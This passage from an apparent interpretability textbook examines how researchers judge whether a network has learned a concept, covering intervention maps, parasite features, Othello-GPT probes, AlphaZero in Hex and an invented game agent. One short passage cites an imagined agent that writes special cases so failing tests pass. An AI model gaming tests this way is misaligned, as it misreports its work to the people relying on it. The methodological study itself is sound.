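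To test whether training can produce such maps, they repeated the original DAS experiment, in which a network judges whether two pairs of items match in the same way. They compared maps that use individual neurons, linear maps equivalent to rotations, and nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. With the linear maps, the IIA for the expected algorithms dropped substantially in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the comparisons. With the nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random parameters.

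One algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at around 50% with all three classes. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small to find this variable. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should write "Juana". The symbolic model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger language models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned the symbolic model with the two smallest language models after training, though less accurately.

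These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. An untrained model's internal state still carries information about the sentence, and some internal states lead it to write "Juana". The researcher can train the map to connect the two, which supplies the solution that the model lacks.

Simpler maps did better as training went on. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps followed the model's own performance most closely, which suggests that they are the right choice. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

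### Swaps that activate an unused direction

False matches can occur even when the researcher is restricted to single directions. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described one kind in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). A direction can appear to control the output because it combines two others, one that tracks the concept but does not affect the output and one that affects the output but is normally inactive.

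Suppose a small agent has three activations, $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$, and leaves items apart when $s_3+2s_2>0$. A pickaxe produces the state $(1,0,1)$ and dirt produces $(-1,0,-1)$. The first activation tracks tools but has no effect on the output. The second would have a strong effect, but it is always zero, so the agent relies on the third. The table shows what happens when a researcher starts with the state for dirt and replaces its component along each of several directions with the pickaxe's component.

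| Direction copied | New state | $s_3+2s_2$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,0,-1)$ | −1 | Stacks the dirt |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(-1,0,-1)$ | −1 | Stacks the dirt |
| $(1,1,0)$ | $(0,1,-1)$ | 1 | Leaves it apart |
| $(0,0,1)$ | $(-1,0,1)$ | 1 | Leaves it apart |
| $(1,0,1)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 | Leaves it apart |

Copying either the first or the second activation alone has no effect, but copying along the diagonal between them has exactly the effect that the symbolic model predicts. This swap reads "tool" from the first activation and writes it into the second, which the agent never uses in ordinary play. DAS could select this diagonal as easily as the third activation.

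Makelov and colleagues considered such a direction unfaithful because it relies on a part of the state that has no effect on the output. Wu, Atticus Geiger (also an author of the first paper) and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation may also include such a part, so its presence cannot be the criterion for unfaithfulness. In the last row of the table, for example, the direction along which pickaxes and dirt really differ is $(1,0,1)$, although the agent ignores the first activation.

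The reply succeeds against that criterion, but the diagonal still describes this agent badly. Copying along it produces the state $(0,1,-1)$, which never occurs in ordinary play, while copying along $(1,0,1)$ produces an ordinary pickaxe state. Deleting the first two activations also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the agent doesn't need anything on the diagonal.

### Parasite features

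A swap can also connect two directions that are both active in ordinary use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine a copy with one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy always gives the same output as the original.

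The copy contains a direction that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can use a new direction halfway between this one and the gender neuron. Swapping along the new direction from "the woman" to "the man" then makes the model favour "are" over "is". The model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, although it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

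Linear maps more general than rotations make this easier. When the map has one direction for the concept, a swap takes the form

$$s'=s_{\text{base}}+\bigl(r\cdot(s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{base}})\bigr)\,w,\qquad r\cdot w=1.$$

The swap measures the difference between the two states along $r$ and makes a change along $w$. Let $d$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $d$ distinguishes the inputs and $t$ steers the output. If $r=d$ and $w=d+\lambda t$, any difference along $d$ produces a push along $t$ that is $\lambda$ times as large.

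For the invented agent, $d$ might distinguish day from night and $t$ might affect whether it stacks items. Suppose the state's position along $d$ is between 0.95 and 1.05 by day and between −1.05 and −0.95 by night, and a push of 6 along $t$ always changes the agent's action. With $\lambda=4$, a swap between day and night produces a push of at least $4\times1.9=7.6$, which is enough to change the action. A swap between two daytime scenes produces a push of at most $4\times0.1=0.4$, which has no effect if the agent is never that close to switching actions. The swaps would therefore fit a symbolic model in which the time of day controls stacking.

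In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, so the map cannot amplify the push. If the two states have the same position along $t$, the push is at most half the difference along $d$, which is about 1 here. A push of 6 would require day and night to be at least 12 apart along $d$. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

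They tested this on real models with a class of maps only slightly wider than rotations. Each map rotates the internal state and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In the deliberately nonsensical agreement task, masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects took plural ones. In their main model, Pythia-1b, the wider maps had strong effects and did better than rotations.

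In Qwen2-1.5b, the best wider map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, the wider map multiplied them by about 12 and the rotation by about 13. Sutter and colleagues don't settle whether the rotations had also found parasite features in GPT2-medium. Since no one expects gender to control the verb, the rotations' success there is at least a reason not to trust a rotation because of its score.

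The other main task, addition, was one that researchers had taken seriously. Llama-3.1-8B might use a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64, and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues had tested for this. Rotations had mostly failed to find the variable, but the wider maps succeeded. Using them to swap in the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, changed the model's answer from 91 to 81.

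But the same kind of map could also make the carry variable change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy in every case. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when there is a one to carry, so success in changing it by 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two coordinates the map had found. Llama's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. This doesn't prove that the coordinates were unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model might also represent the carry nonlinearly. The test with other numbers is more convincing, because it shows directly that these maps can produce effects that aren't part of addition.

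Sutter and colleagues also moved states to many points in the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. In the carry and gender tasks, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. In the task where subjects and verbs genuinely agree in number, each group of inputs was already in the region that produces the matching output.

### Whether generalisation is a good enough defence

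In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the 2025 theorem but still defend causal abstraction. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. Even a complicated map can show a researcher how to control the network, but to be a good explanation of what the network does, the algorithm should also help to predict its behaviour in new situations.

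One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs of items. One part, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output is a copy of $D_2$. A reversible map can make the circuit appear to compare each pair and then compare the results. It does this by treating "$D_1$ and $D_2$ agree" as the result for the second pair. To change the result for the first pair under this map, a researcher would have to overwrite $D_1$ and also rewire $D_2$. Few people would say that the circuit works in two steps, since nothing in it uses $D_1$.

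Geiger and colleagues explain this intuition by considering what each algorithm would lead us to expect in new cases. Suppose a child who sees two shapes and two faces can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with a pair of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the algorithm describes at most what the child does with shapes and faces. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

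Requiring predictions about new cases easily rules out Putnam's rock. His definition of A and B covers only seven minutes, so it gives no prediction for the eighth. The table of 1,000 recorded moments also fails, because it has no entry for the next moment.

The requirement also counts against the nonlinear maps, at least in one experiment. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the task about Juana and Kristi, IIA was low on the test sentences. But the maps had generalised to ordinary test data, so the test is useful only if the new cases differ from the training cases in a way that matters. Geiger and colleagues also write that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn the maps that exist according to the theorem. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, this was true only for the algorithm that copies the first item. Maps for other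 algorithms were easy to learn, so the difficulty of finding a false map gives little protection against accepting one.

New cases are less useful against illusory directions and parasite features. In the example with three activations, the misleading diagonal works for any new item, as long as the first activation still tracks tools. Sutter and colleagues also found a parasite feature that worked on new words. They trained a map to make Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. They used nouns such as "dinner" and "film" in the training sentences, then tested the map on sentences with new adjectives and new nouns, such as "breakfast" and "concert". Swapping the topic made the intended judgement 37 times more probable relative to the other.

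A symbolic model also predicts what the network does when nobody intervenes. The gender model predicts "the woman next to the counter are", which a competent language model doesn't write. Ordinary behaviour therefore refutes the gender model, but it can't refute the carry model, which gives the right answer to every sum. To test the carry model, the researcher needs other evidence, such as what happens after deleting the coordinates or trying to make the same variable change the answer by 3.

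Geiger and colleagues are right that a map should reflect how the network works, and that a map's success in predicting new behaviour is good evidence that it does. But they offer no general test of whether a map reflects how the network works, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of agent and task. Their defence is therefore a reason to restrict the maps, but it doesn't settle which restriction to use.

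### A board inside Othello-GPT

Research on a small network called Othello-GPT shows how much the choice of structure and maps matters. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from only the list of moves so far. They then trained probes to read from its internal state whether each square was black, white or empty.

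Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got about 2% wrong in the best case. Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probes to change the network's internal state to represent a different board, and its predictions of legal moves changed to match. The evidence seemed to show that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler description later in 2023. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfectly accurate, and changing the state along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves as expected.

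The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when $mp=1$. A linear probe that reads $m$ and $p$ computes

$$f(m,p)=am+bp+k,$$

and it should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with black discs require $a+b+k>0$ and $-a-b+k>0$, and adding these gives $k>0$. The two cases with white discs require $a-b+k<0$ and $-a+b+k<0$, which gives $k<0$. No linear probe can satisfy all four.

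| Labels | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Many errors | Few errors |
| Own, opponent's or empty | Few errors | Can do at least as well as linear ones |

A researcher who allowed only linear probes and only the colours would have concluded that the network had no accurate representation of the board. The same could happen with the invented agent. If it represents whether an item is useful for its current job, a linear probe for "tool" might fail even though one for "useful for the current job" would easily read the structure.

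Trying more vocabularies also increases the chance of a false match. There is a good independent reason to label discs as the player's own or the opponent's, because the rules for legal moves are then the same for both players. The successful interventions are further evidence for these labels. A vocabulary found after hundreds of attempts would need new tests.

Researchers who agreed on the variables still didn't know how the network computes them. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others argued that the network updates the board with many local rules. For example, a rule might apply only when the last move was on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. They found neurons whose activity matched such rules.

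This doesn't contradict the evidence that the network represents and uses the board. The probes and interventions concerned the values of the variables, while the dispute is about the rule for updating the board. The evidence supports the claim that the network "has a model of Othello" if that means only that it tracks the discs and uses that information to choose moves, but the many local rules count against the claim if it means that one general rule updates every square. Likewise, the invented agent might have one direction for Tool that controls stacking but set it with separate rules for stone and iron pickaxes. Whether it passes would depend on whether the concept claim requires a shared rule.

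### What to fix before looking

The researcher should settle these questions before examining the agent, because changing the answer to any of them afterwards can turn a failure into a success. The table gives one possible set of choices for the pickaxe claim.

| Choice | For the pickaxe claim |
|---|---|
| Variables | Tool (yes or no) and the kind of item, with labels from Luanti's item rules |
| Relations | Tool controls both stacking and repair. Digging changes a pickaxe's wear but not the value of Tool |
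| Map class | Rotations of the 512 activations, with one direction for Tool |
| Interventions | Swaps between states from real play, using the same direction in stacking and repair scenes. Bronze pickaxes and grey ornaments appear only in the final test |
| Tolerance | At least 95% of predictions correct for each material, and separately for bases and sources |
| Controls | The same search on untrained copies of the agent, and on false concepts such as "it is night" and "the item's name has an odd number of letters" |

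Rotations are a reasonable starting point because they cannot amplify small differences, but the GPT2-medium experiments are a reason to run the controls anyway. The controls should use the same number of training pairs and the same scoring as the real concept. Each false concept also needs its own baseline, the score of a map that does nothing.

False concepts must have the right form to be a fair comparison. For "it is night", the researcher can train a map so that swapping between day and night changes whether the agent stacks its items, while swapping between two daytime scenes changes nothing. If this map works nearly as well as the map for Tool, the map class is too permissive for the score to count as evidence. Testing an untrained copy of the agent instead shows whether the search can create the behaviour without using anything the agent learned.

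If rotations fail, the agent may still have the concept in a form that rotations can't capture. The researcher can then try a wider class of maps, but has to repeat the controls with it. Suppose rotations score 71% for Tool and the wider class scores 97%, on swaps where a map that does nothing would score 50%. If the wider class also scores 95% for the control "it is night" against the same baseline, the extra 26 points are almost no evidence that the agent uses Tool.

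## What to conclude when tests and maps disagree

Even if a researcher fixes all these choices in advance, the test battery and the map may still give different answers. Few studies show how often this happens, because few researchers apply both methods to the same system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares behavioural and internal evidence about language models and concludes that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere. The strongest internal evidence comes from limited domains such as board games, and one of the most thorough comparisons of the two methods is also about a board game.

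### Behaviour first: AlphaZero playing Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studies AlphaZero agents that play on a nine-by-nine board. In each agent, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses its output to try out continuations and choose a move. During training, the network learns to suggest the moves that the search prefers.

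The researchers tested nine patterns that Hex players treat as concepts. Seven help the player who has them. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other and the pieces connect. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are places where a player should not waste a move.

Lovering and colleagues applied both methods to 21 saved copies of the agent. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and some without, and trained linear probes on every layer of the network. They used shuffled boards as a selectivity control. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 positions for each concept. For the seven helpful patterns, they set up the test so that the agent won if it answered the opponent's attack as the concept requires and lost otherwise. For dead and captured cells, they let the agent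 play on against itself and checked whether it filled a useless cell.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The researchers compared the timing by noting when each measure first rose 5% above its baseline. The behavioural measures reached this point before the probe measures did, although both levelled off near the end of training.

This order is possible because AlphaZero's move also depends on the search, which runs the network on many later boards. The search can find the winning reply by trying it out, even if the network's state for the current board doesn't mark the pattern at all. An agent's action can't carry more information about a concept than the internal state that produces it, but here that state includes the results of the search.

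Lovering and colleagues think this order arises because the search discovers the concept first, and the network picks it up later by learning to match the search. Their evidence is that the search began to pass the tests before the network's own suggestions did. So the agent that passed the tests combined the network with the search, while the probes examined only the network. It would be fairer to compare the probe results with the moves the network suggests without search.

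The researchers also describe two limits of their study. First, they did not run a causal test, so they cannot show that the agent misuses a concept on the boards where its network fails to recognise it. Second, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain in every forced position, so a single rule, "interrupt the opponent's chain", could explain a pass on any test of a helpful pattern. They reply to the second point that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, and that the agent would still need the pattern to interrupt the chain.

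That reply is weaker for the bridge, where filling the opponent's last open cell is enough. The shared rule could also explain the timing, because if the agent learned to block before it learned the individual patterns, its test results would improve before the probes could find any pattern. Testing the agent on positions where blocking and the pattern require different moves would separate the two explanations.

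The tests for dead and captured cells had a different problem. At the end of training, the agent still made useless moves in 25% of them. The probes were also less accurate for these two concepts, so both results seem to show that the agent had learned them poorly. But training rewards the agent for winning, however long it takes, and a useless move does no harm in a game it has already won. The supplement to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes a position in which the agent was certain to win, and in 49 of 100 continuations it took more moves than necessary. Pass rates for the helpful patterns also dropped when the researchers did not force the position. The agent may therefore have failed 25% of the tests only because it had no reason to avoid useless moves. To find out whether it can recognise a dead cell, a tester would need positions in which filling one loses the game.

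### Internals first: hidden capabilities and hidden knowledge

Other researchers have found the opposite order. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small image generator on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked it for a small blue circle, which it had never seen. To succeed, it had to treat size and colour as separate concepts and combine them in a new way.

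With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried two other methods on the same saved copies. They either added or subtracted the component for a concept such as "blue" inside the network, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods produced the picture in all five runs from about step 6,000.

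The interventions probably did not supply an ability the network lacked, because neither method produced the right picture in copies from before about step 6,000. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished network that processes the prompt and put it into earlier copies, which worked from about the same step. They concluded that the network first learns to vary colour and size separately, and only later learns to connect the prompt to that ability.

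They found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After two million steps, a network still could not produce an image of a woman with a hat when they asked for one, but it could when they intervened on its internal state. Most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, however, and they say further work is needed to find out how far their findings apply to real data.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that language models hold but don't express. They measured knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers to a question. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of incorrect ones and $S$ the score, then

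$$K=\frac{|\{(a,b):\ a\in A,\ b\in B,\ S(a)>S(b)\}|}{|A|\,|B|}.$$

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's internal state. By this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

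In one example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, $K$ was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that the model had a less than 1% probability of writing that answer.

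The probe had an advantage over the external scores because the researchers trained only the probe, using labelled answers to other questions. Part of the gap may come from this training, so a stricter comparison would also train an external score on the same labels. However, the probe can't simply have learned to prefer answers that the model is likely to write, because it would then have given low ranks to the answers that the model never wrote.

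Even if the whole gap is real, it concerns the information requirement. Gekhman and colleagues showed that a person can use the information inside a model, since accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% when the probe chose among 1,000 of the model's answers. They did not show that the models use this information when they answer.

### Why the order differs

These studies do not contradict one another, because some of their tests made it easier than others for the concept to show in behaviour. In Hex, the tree search could make up for what the network had not yet learned, and each position was designed so that the agent had to find the right move. Park and colleagues tested the image generator with ordinary prompts, without any such help. Gekhman and colleagues' test was harder when the model had to write the answer than when it had to say whether a given answer was correct.

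Some of the hidden abilities also showed up in behaviour when the model was prompted differently. Exaggerated prompts, which are a behavioural test, revealed the image generator's ability as early as the internal intervention did. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, asking the model to judge an answer gave the best external score in every setting, which explains most of why Llama's gap was small. When one set of behavioural tests misses an ability, another set may therefore still find it.

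The two studies also used different kinds of map. Lovering and colleagues used probes to read the network's state without changing it, so they could tell when information about a concept appeared but not when the network began to use it. Park and colleagues intervened on the network and looked at the picture it then produced, which is direct evidence that the network can act on the concept. The choice of threshold also affects whether the test or the map appears to show the concept first, because a probe that already scores well before training has little room to improve. Two of the Hex concepts, bottlenecks and ladder escapes, were so easy to detect that the probes for them had low selectivity.

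Neither behavioural nor internal evidence always appears first. In the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, both kinds of evidence for planning appeared at about the same stage of training. Researchers who want to establish when an agent learned a concept should therefore report separately when it met each requirement, and say which tests and which map they used.

### Two ways to add on a clock

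Two networks can also pass the same tests, contain the same easily found structure and still compute the answer differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 59, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12.

In most of the networks, each number $t$ becomes a point on a circle at angle $wt$, where $w=2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. Some networks then use what the researchers call the Clock algorithm. They add the two angles and give each possible answer $c$ the score

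$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of that line depends only on the sum. The network can therefore read the sum from the line. Its score for each answer is

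$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which falls to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but both pairs give the same point, so the network can't get the sum from that point alone. It compensates by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

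A probe for the circle would succeed on both kinds of network, so finding the circle does not show which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two by testing each formula's predictions. In the Pizza network they examined most closely, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. On a scale from 0 (it depends only on the difference) to 1 (it doesn't depend on the difference at all), the Pizza network scored 0.17 and a Clock network 0.85.

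That last test needs only the scores that the network gives its answers, not access to its internal state. The two networks choose the same answers, so to see a difference in their behaviour, a tester must also record how strongly each network favours its answer.

Later papers dispute how different the algorithms are. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 11. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the networks share the final step from internal states to output scores, though it covers only modular addition. The networks can therefore follow the same algorithm at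 one level of description and different ones at a more detailed level, so a concept claim about the algorithm has to specify the level.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed a more extreme case. One small network has loops and the other is a simple chain, but at a fixed delay they have exactly the same probability of each output for every input. Suppose each trial provides evidence $D$ on average for one network over the other, measured in natural logarithms. To reach odds of 20 to 1, a researcher needs about

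$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{D}$$

trials. For inputs and outputs at this delay, $D=0$, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one internal unit separates the networks in about 17 trials, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.18. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate. They then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the running answer, meaning that swapping the group had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This shows that accuracy doesn't determine how a network stores a variable. The difference in the number of units would not affect the pickaxe claim, though, because that claim sets no limit on how many activations may carry "tool".

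### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest argument that such differences matter. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input.

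The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. No one had set out to breed a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the picture by the usual method of reducing its error step by step. This network had the same arrangement of neurons but started from new random parameters. The two pictures are effectively identical.

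Because the input is a position, the researchers could also draw each neuron's activation as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the trained copy, the earlier layers show unrelated patterns, and the two halves match only in the final layer. When the researchers varied single parameters, the mouth opened or one eye winked in the Picbreeder network, while the skull lost its shape in the copy.

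Kumar and colleagues call the copy's arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do work that a single one could do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same flaw. For example, in three attempts at each sum, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The researchers point out that it may have learned a single way of counting, or its training may only have covered more cases.

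The comparison has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A network that draws a single picture is a toy example, and the two training methods differ in many ways, so it is unclear which difference produced the tidier network. Combining the copy's neurons differently might also reveal an orderly structure. The researchers checked some other combinations and still found disorder, but this doesn't rule out every combination. The counting example is only indirect evidence, because a model can make such a mistake for other reasons.

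### Whether the difference matters for the concept claim

The mechanism inside an agent doesn't matter for a claim about behaviour alone. The two skull networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could pass one and fail the other. If the invented agent handles pickaxes correctly in all 18 combinations, someone who wants only that result needn't care whether it uses one rule or eighteen. Requiring a particular mechanism could also exclude agents for no good reason. For example, a Pizza network averages points instead of adding angles, but few people would say it can't add.

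Most claims that an agent has learned a concept extend beyond the tested cases, and the agent's internal mechanism is evidence about what it will do in the untested ones. For example, an agent with a separate rule for each familiar material may have none for bronze. Two networks that behave alike now can also diverge with further training. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method in calculus, its arithmetic in physics doesn't improve. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can match on everything a researcher observes and still respond differently when the researcher intervenes.

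The pickaxe claim requires the same part of the agent's state to mark both pickaxes and shovels as tools, so an agent with a separate mechanism for each doesn't satisfy it, even with a perfect test score. Whether the claim should include this requirement depends on how well fractured networks handle new cases. The skulls are weak evidence about that, because they only show what happens when someone alters a network's parameters, and a network that draws a single picture has no new inputs to be tested on.

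Two agents can get the same test scores and still behave differently. *Position* (2026) describes two imaginary agents that each change a buggy program so that it passes all its tests. One has written special cases for the failing tests, and the other has repaired the underlying fault. Anyone who reads the changes can see the difference without looking inside either network. It usually takes less work to examine behaviour more closely in this way before turning to the internals.

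### The four possible results

In the table below, "passed" means the agent met the scoring rule, including on the conflict cases. "Found" means a probe for the concept beat its controls on items it was not trained on. The researcher has not yet intervened on the agent's internal state.

| Tests | Map | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Found | The agent has the concept and uses it. Or it follows a shortcut that the battery missed, and the information the probe reads plays no part | Swap the part of the state that the probe reads and see whether the action changes |
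| Passed | Not found | The concept has a form or location that the probe can't read. Or another part of the system, such as a search, does the work. Or the agent uses a shortcut or many separate rules | Try the probe on a fact that the agent must represent, then try other layers and labels. Turn off the search. Add conflict cases |
| Failed | Found | The agent has the information but doesn't use it, or the signal is too weak to affect the action. Or the test demands some other ability. Or the probe reads something that only correlates with the concept | Repeat the test with a familiar item. Strengthen the signal inside the network. Try the probe on new conflict items |
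| Failed | Not found | The agent has not learned the concept. Or the tests are too hard and the probe is too weak | Run both methods on an agent that is known to have the concept, and on later copies of this one |

Even when the agent passes the behavioural test and a probe finds the concept in its internals, the researcher still has to check that both results reflect the same thing. The agent may pass the test by looking at handles while ignoring the information that the probe reads.

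*Before the Choice* (2026) studied a language model that passed behavioural tests of choosing between two actions, but it did not produce a map of the model's internals. A probe for an intermediate step reached an accuracy of only 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. Further checks showed that the probe was insensitive to which label was which, so its failure was not evidence that the model lacked the representation.

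An improved probe could read the continuation that the model chose but detected no additional signal for the one that the model rejected. This second failure is more informative than the first because the probe had worked on a comparable fact. The finding is exploratory, however, and applies only to that type of probe.

When both methods fail to find a concept, this doesn't prove that the agent hasn't learned it, because both can fail for the same reason. If the screen is too dark for the invented agent to see what it is holding, it will fail the tests, and its internal state will contain nothing for a probe to find. Brighter scenes might change both results.

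### A disagreement about bronze

Suppose a researcher examines a copy of the invented agent saved after 40 million training steps. The researcher trained a probe for "tool" on stone and iron pickaxes, iron shovels, dirt and sticks. The probe reads a position along one direction in the agent's state and outputs "tool" when the position is above 0. In the stacking test, the agent has a full inventory that includes two lots of the same item, and the researcher runs 20 scenes for each kind of item.

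| Item | Average position | Probe's output | Scenes in which the agent tries to stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 1.0 | Tool | 0 of 20 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.9 | Tool | 0 of 20 |
| Bronze pickaxe | 0.4 | Tool | 18 of 20 |
| Grey ornament | −0.5 | Not a tool | 20 of 20 |
| Dirt | −1.0 | Not a tool | 20 of 20 |

The probe correctly classifies both new items, the bronze pickaxe and the ornament, so it is unlikely to be detecting grey heads. But the agent fails with the bronze pickaxe, so it fails the behavioural test even though there is a map of the concept. The scenes are not too difficult, because the agent handles iron pickaxes correctly in all 20.

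Next, the researcher checks whether the agent uses this direction at all. In the scenes with dirt, the researcher sets the position to 1.0, its usual value for an iron pickaxe. The agent now leaves the dirt apart in 19 of 20 scenes, so the direction does affect stacking.

The researcher then raises the position for dirt in small steps and finds that the agent stops stacking at about 0.6. This suggests that the two methods disagree because the bronze pickaxe's position of 0.4 is above the probe's threshold of 0 but below the agent's threshold of 0.6. The probe's threshold came from training the probe, and the agent need not use the same one.

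The researcher tests this explanation on bronze itself by moving the bronze pickaxe's position from 0.4 to 1.0. The agent then leaves the pickaxes apart in 19 of 20 scenes. If it had kept stacking them, the researcher would have looked for a separate rule about bronze elsewhere in the state. Park and colleagues got a similar result with exaggerated prompts, where a stronger signal for "blue" was enough to produce the right picture.

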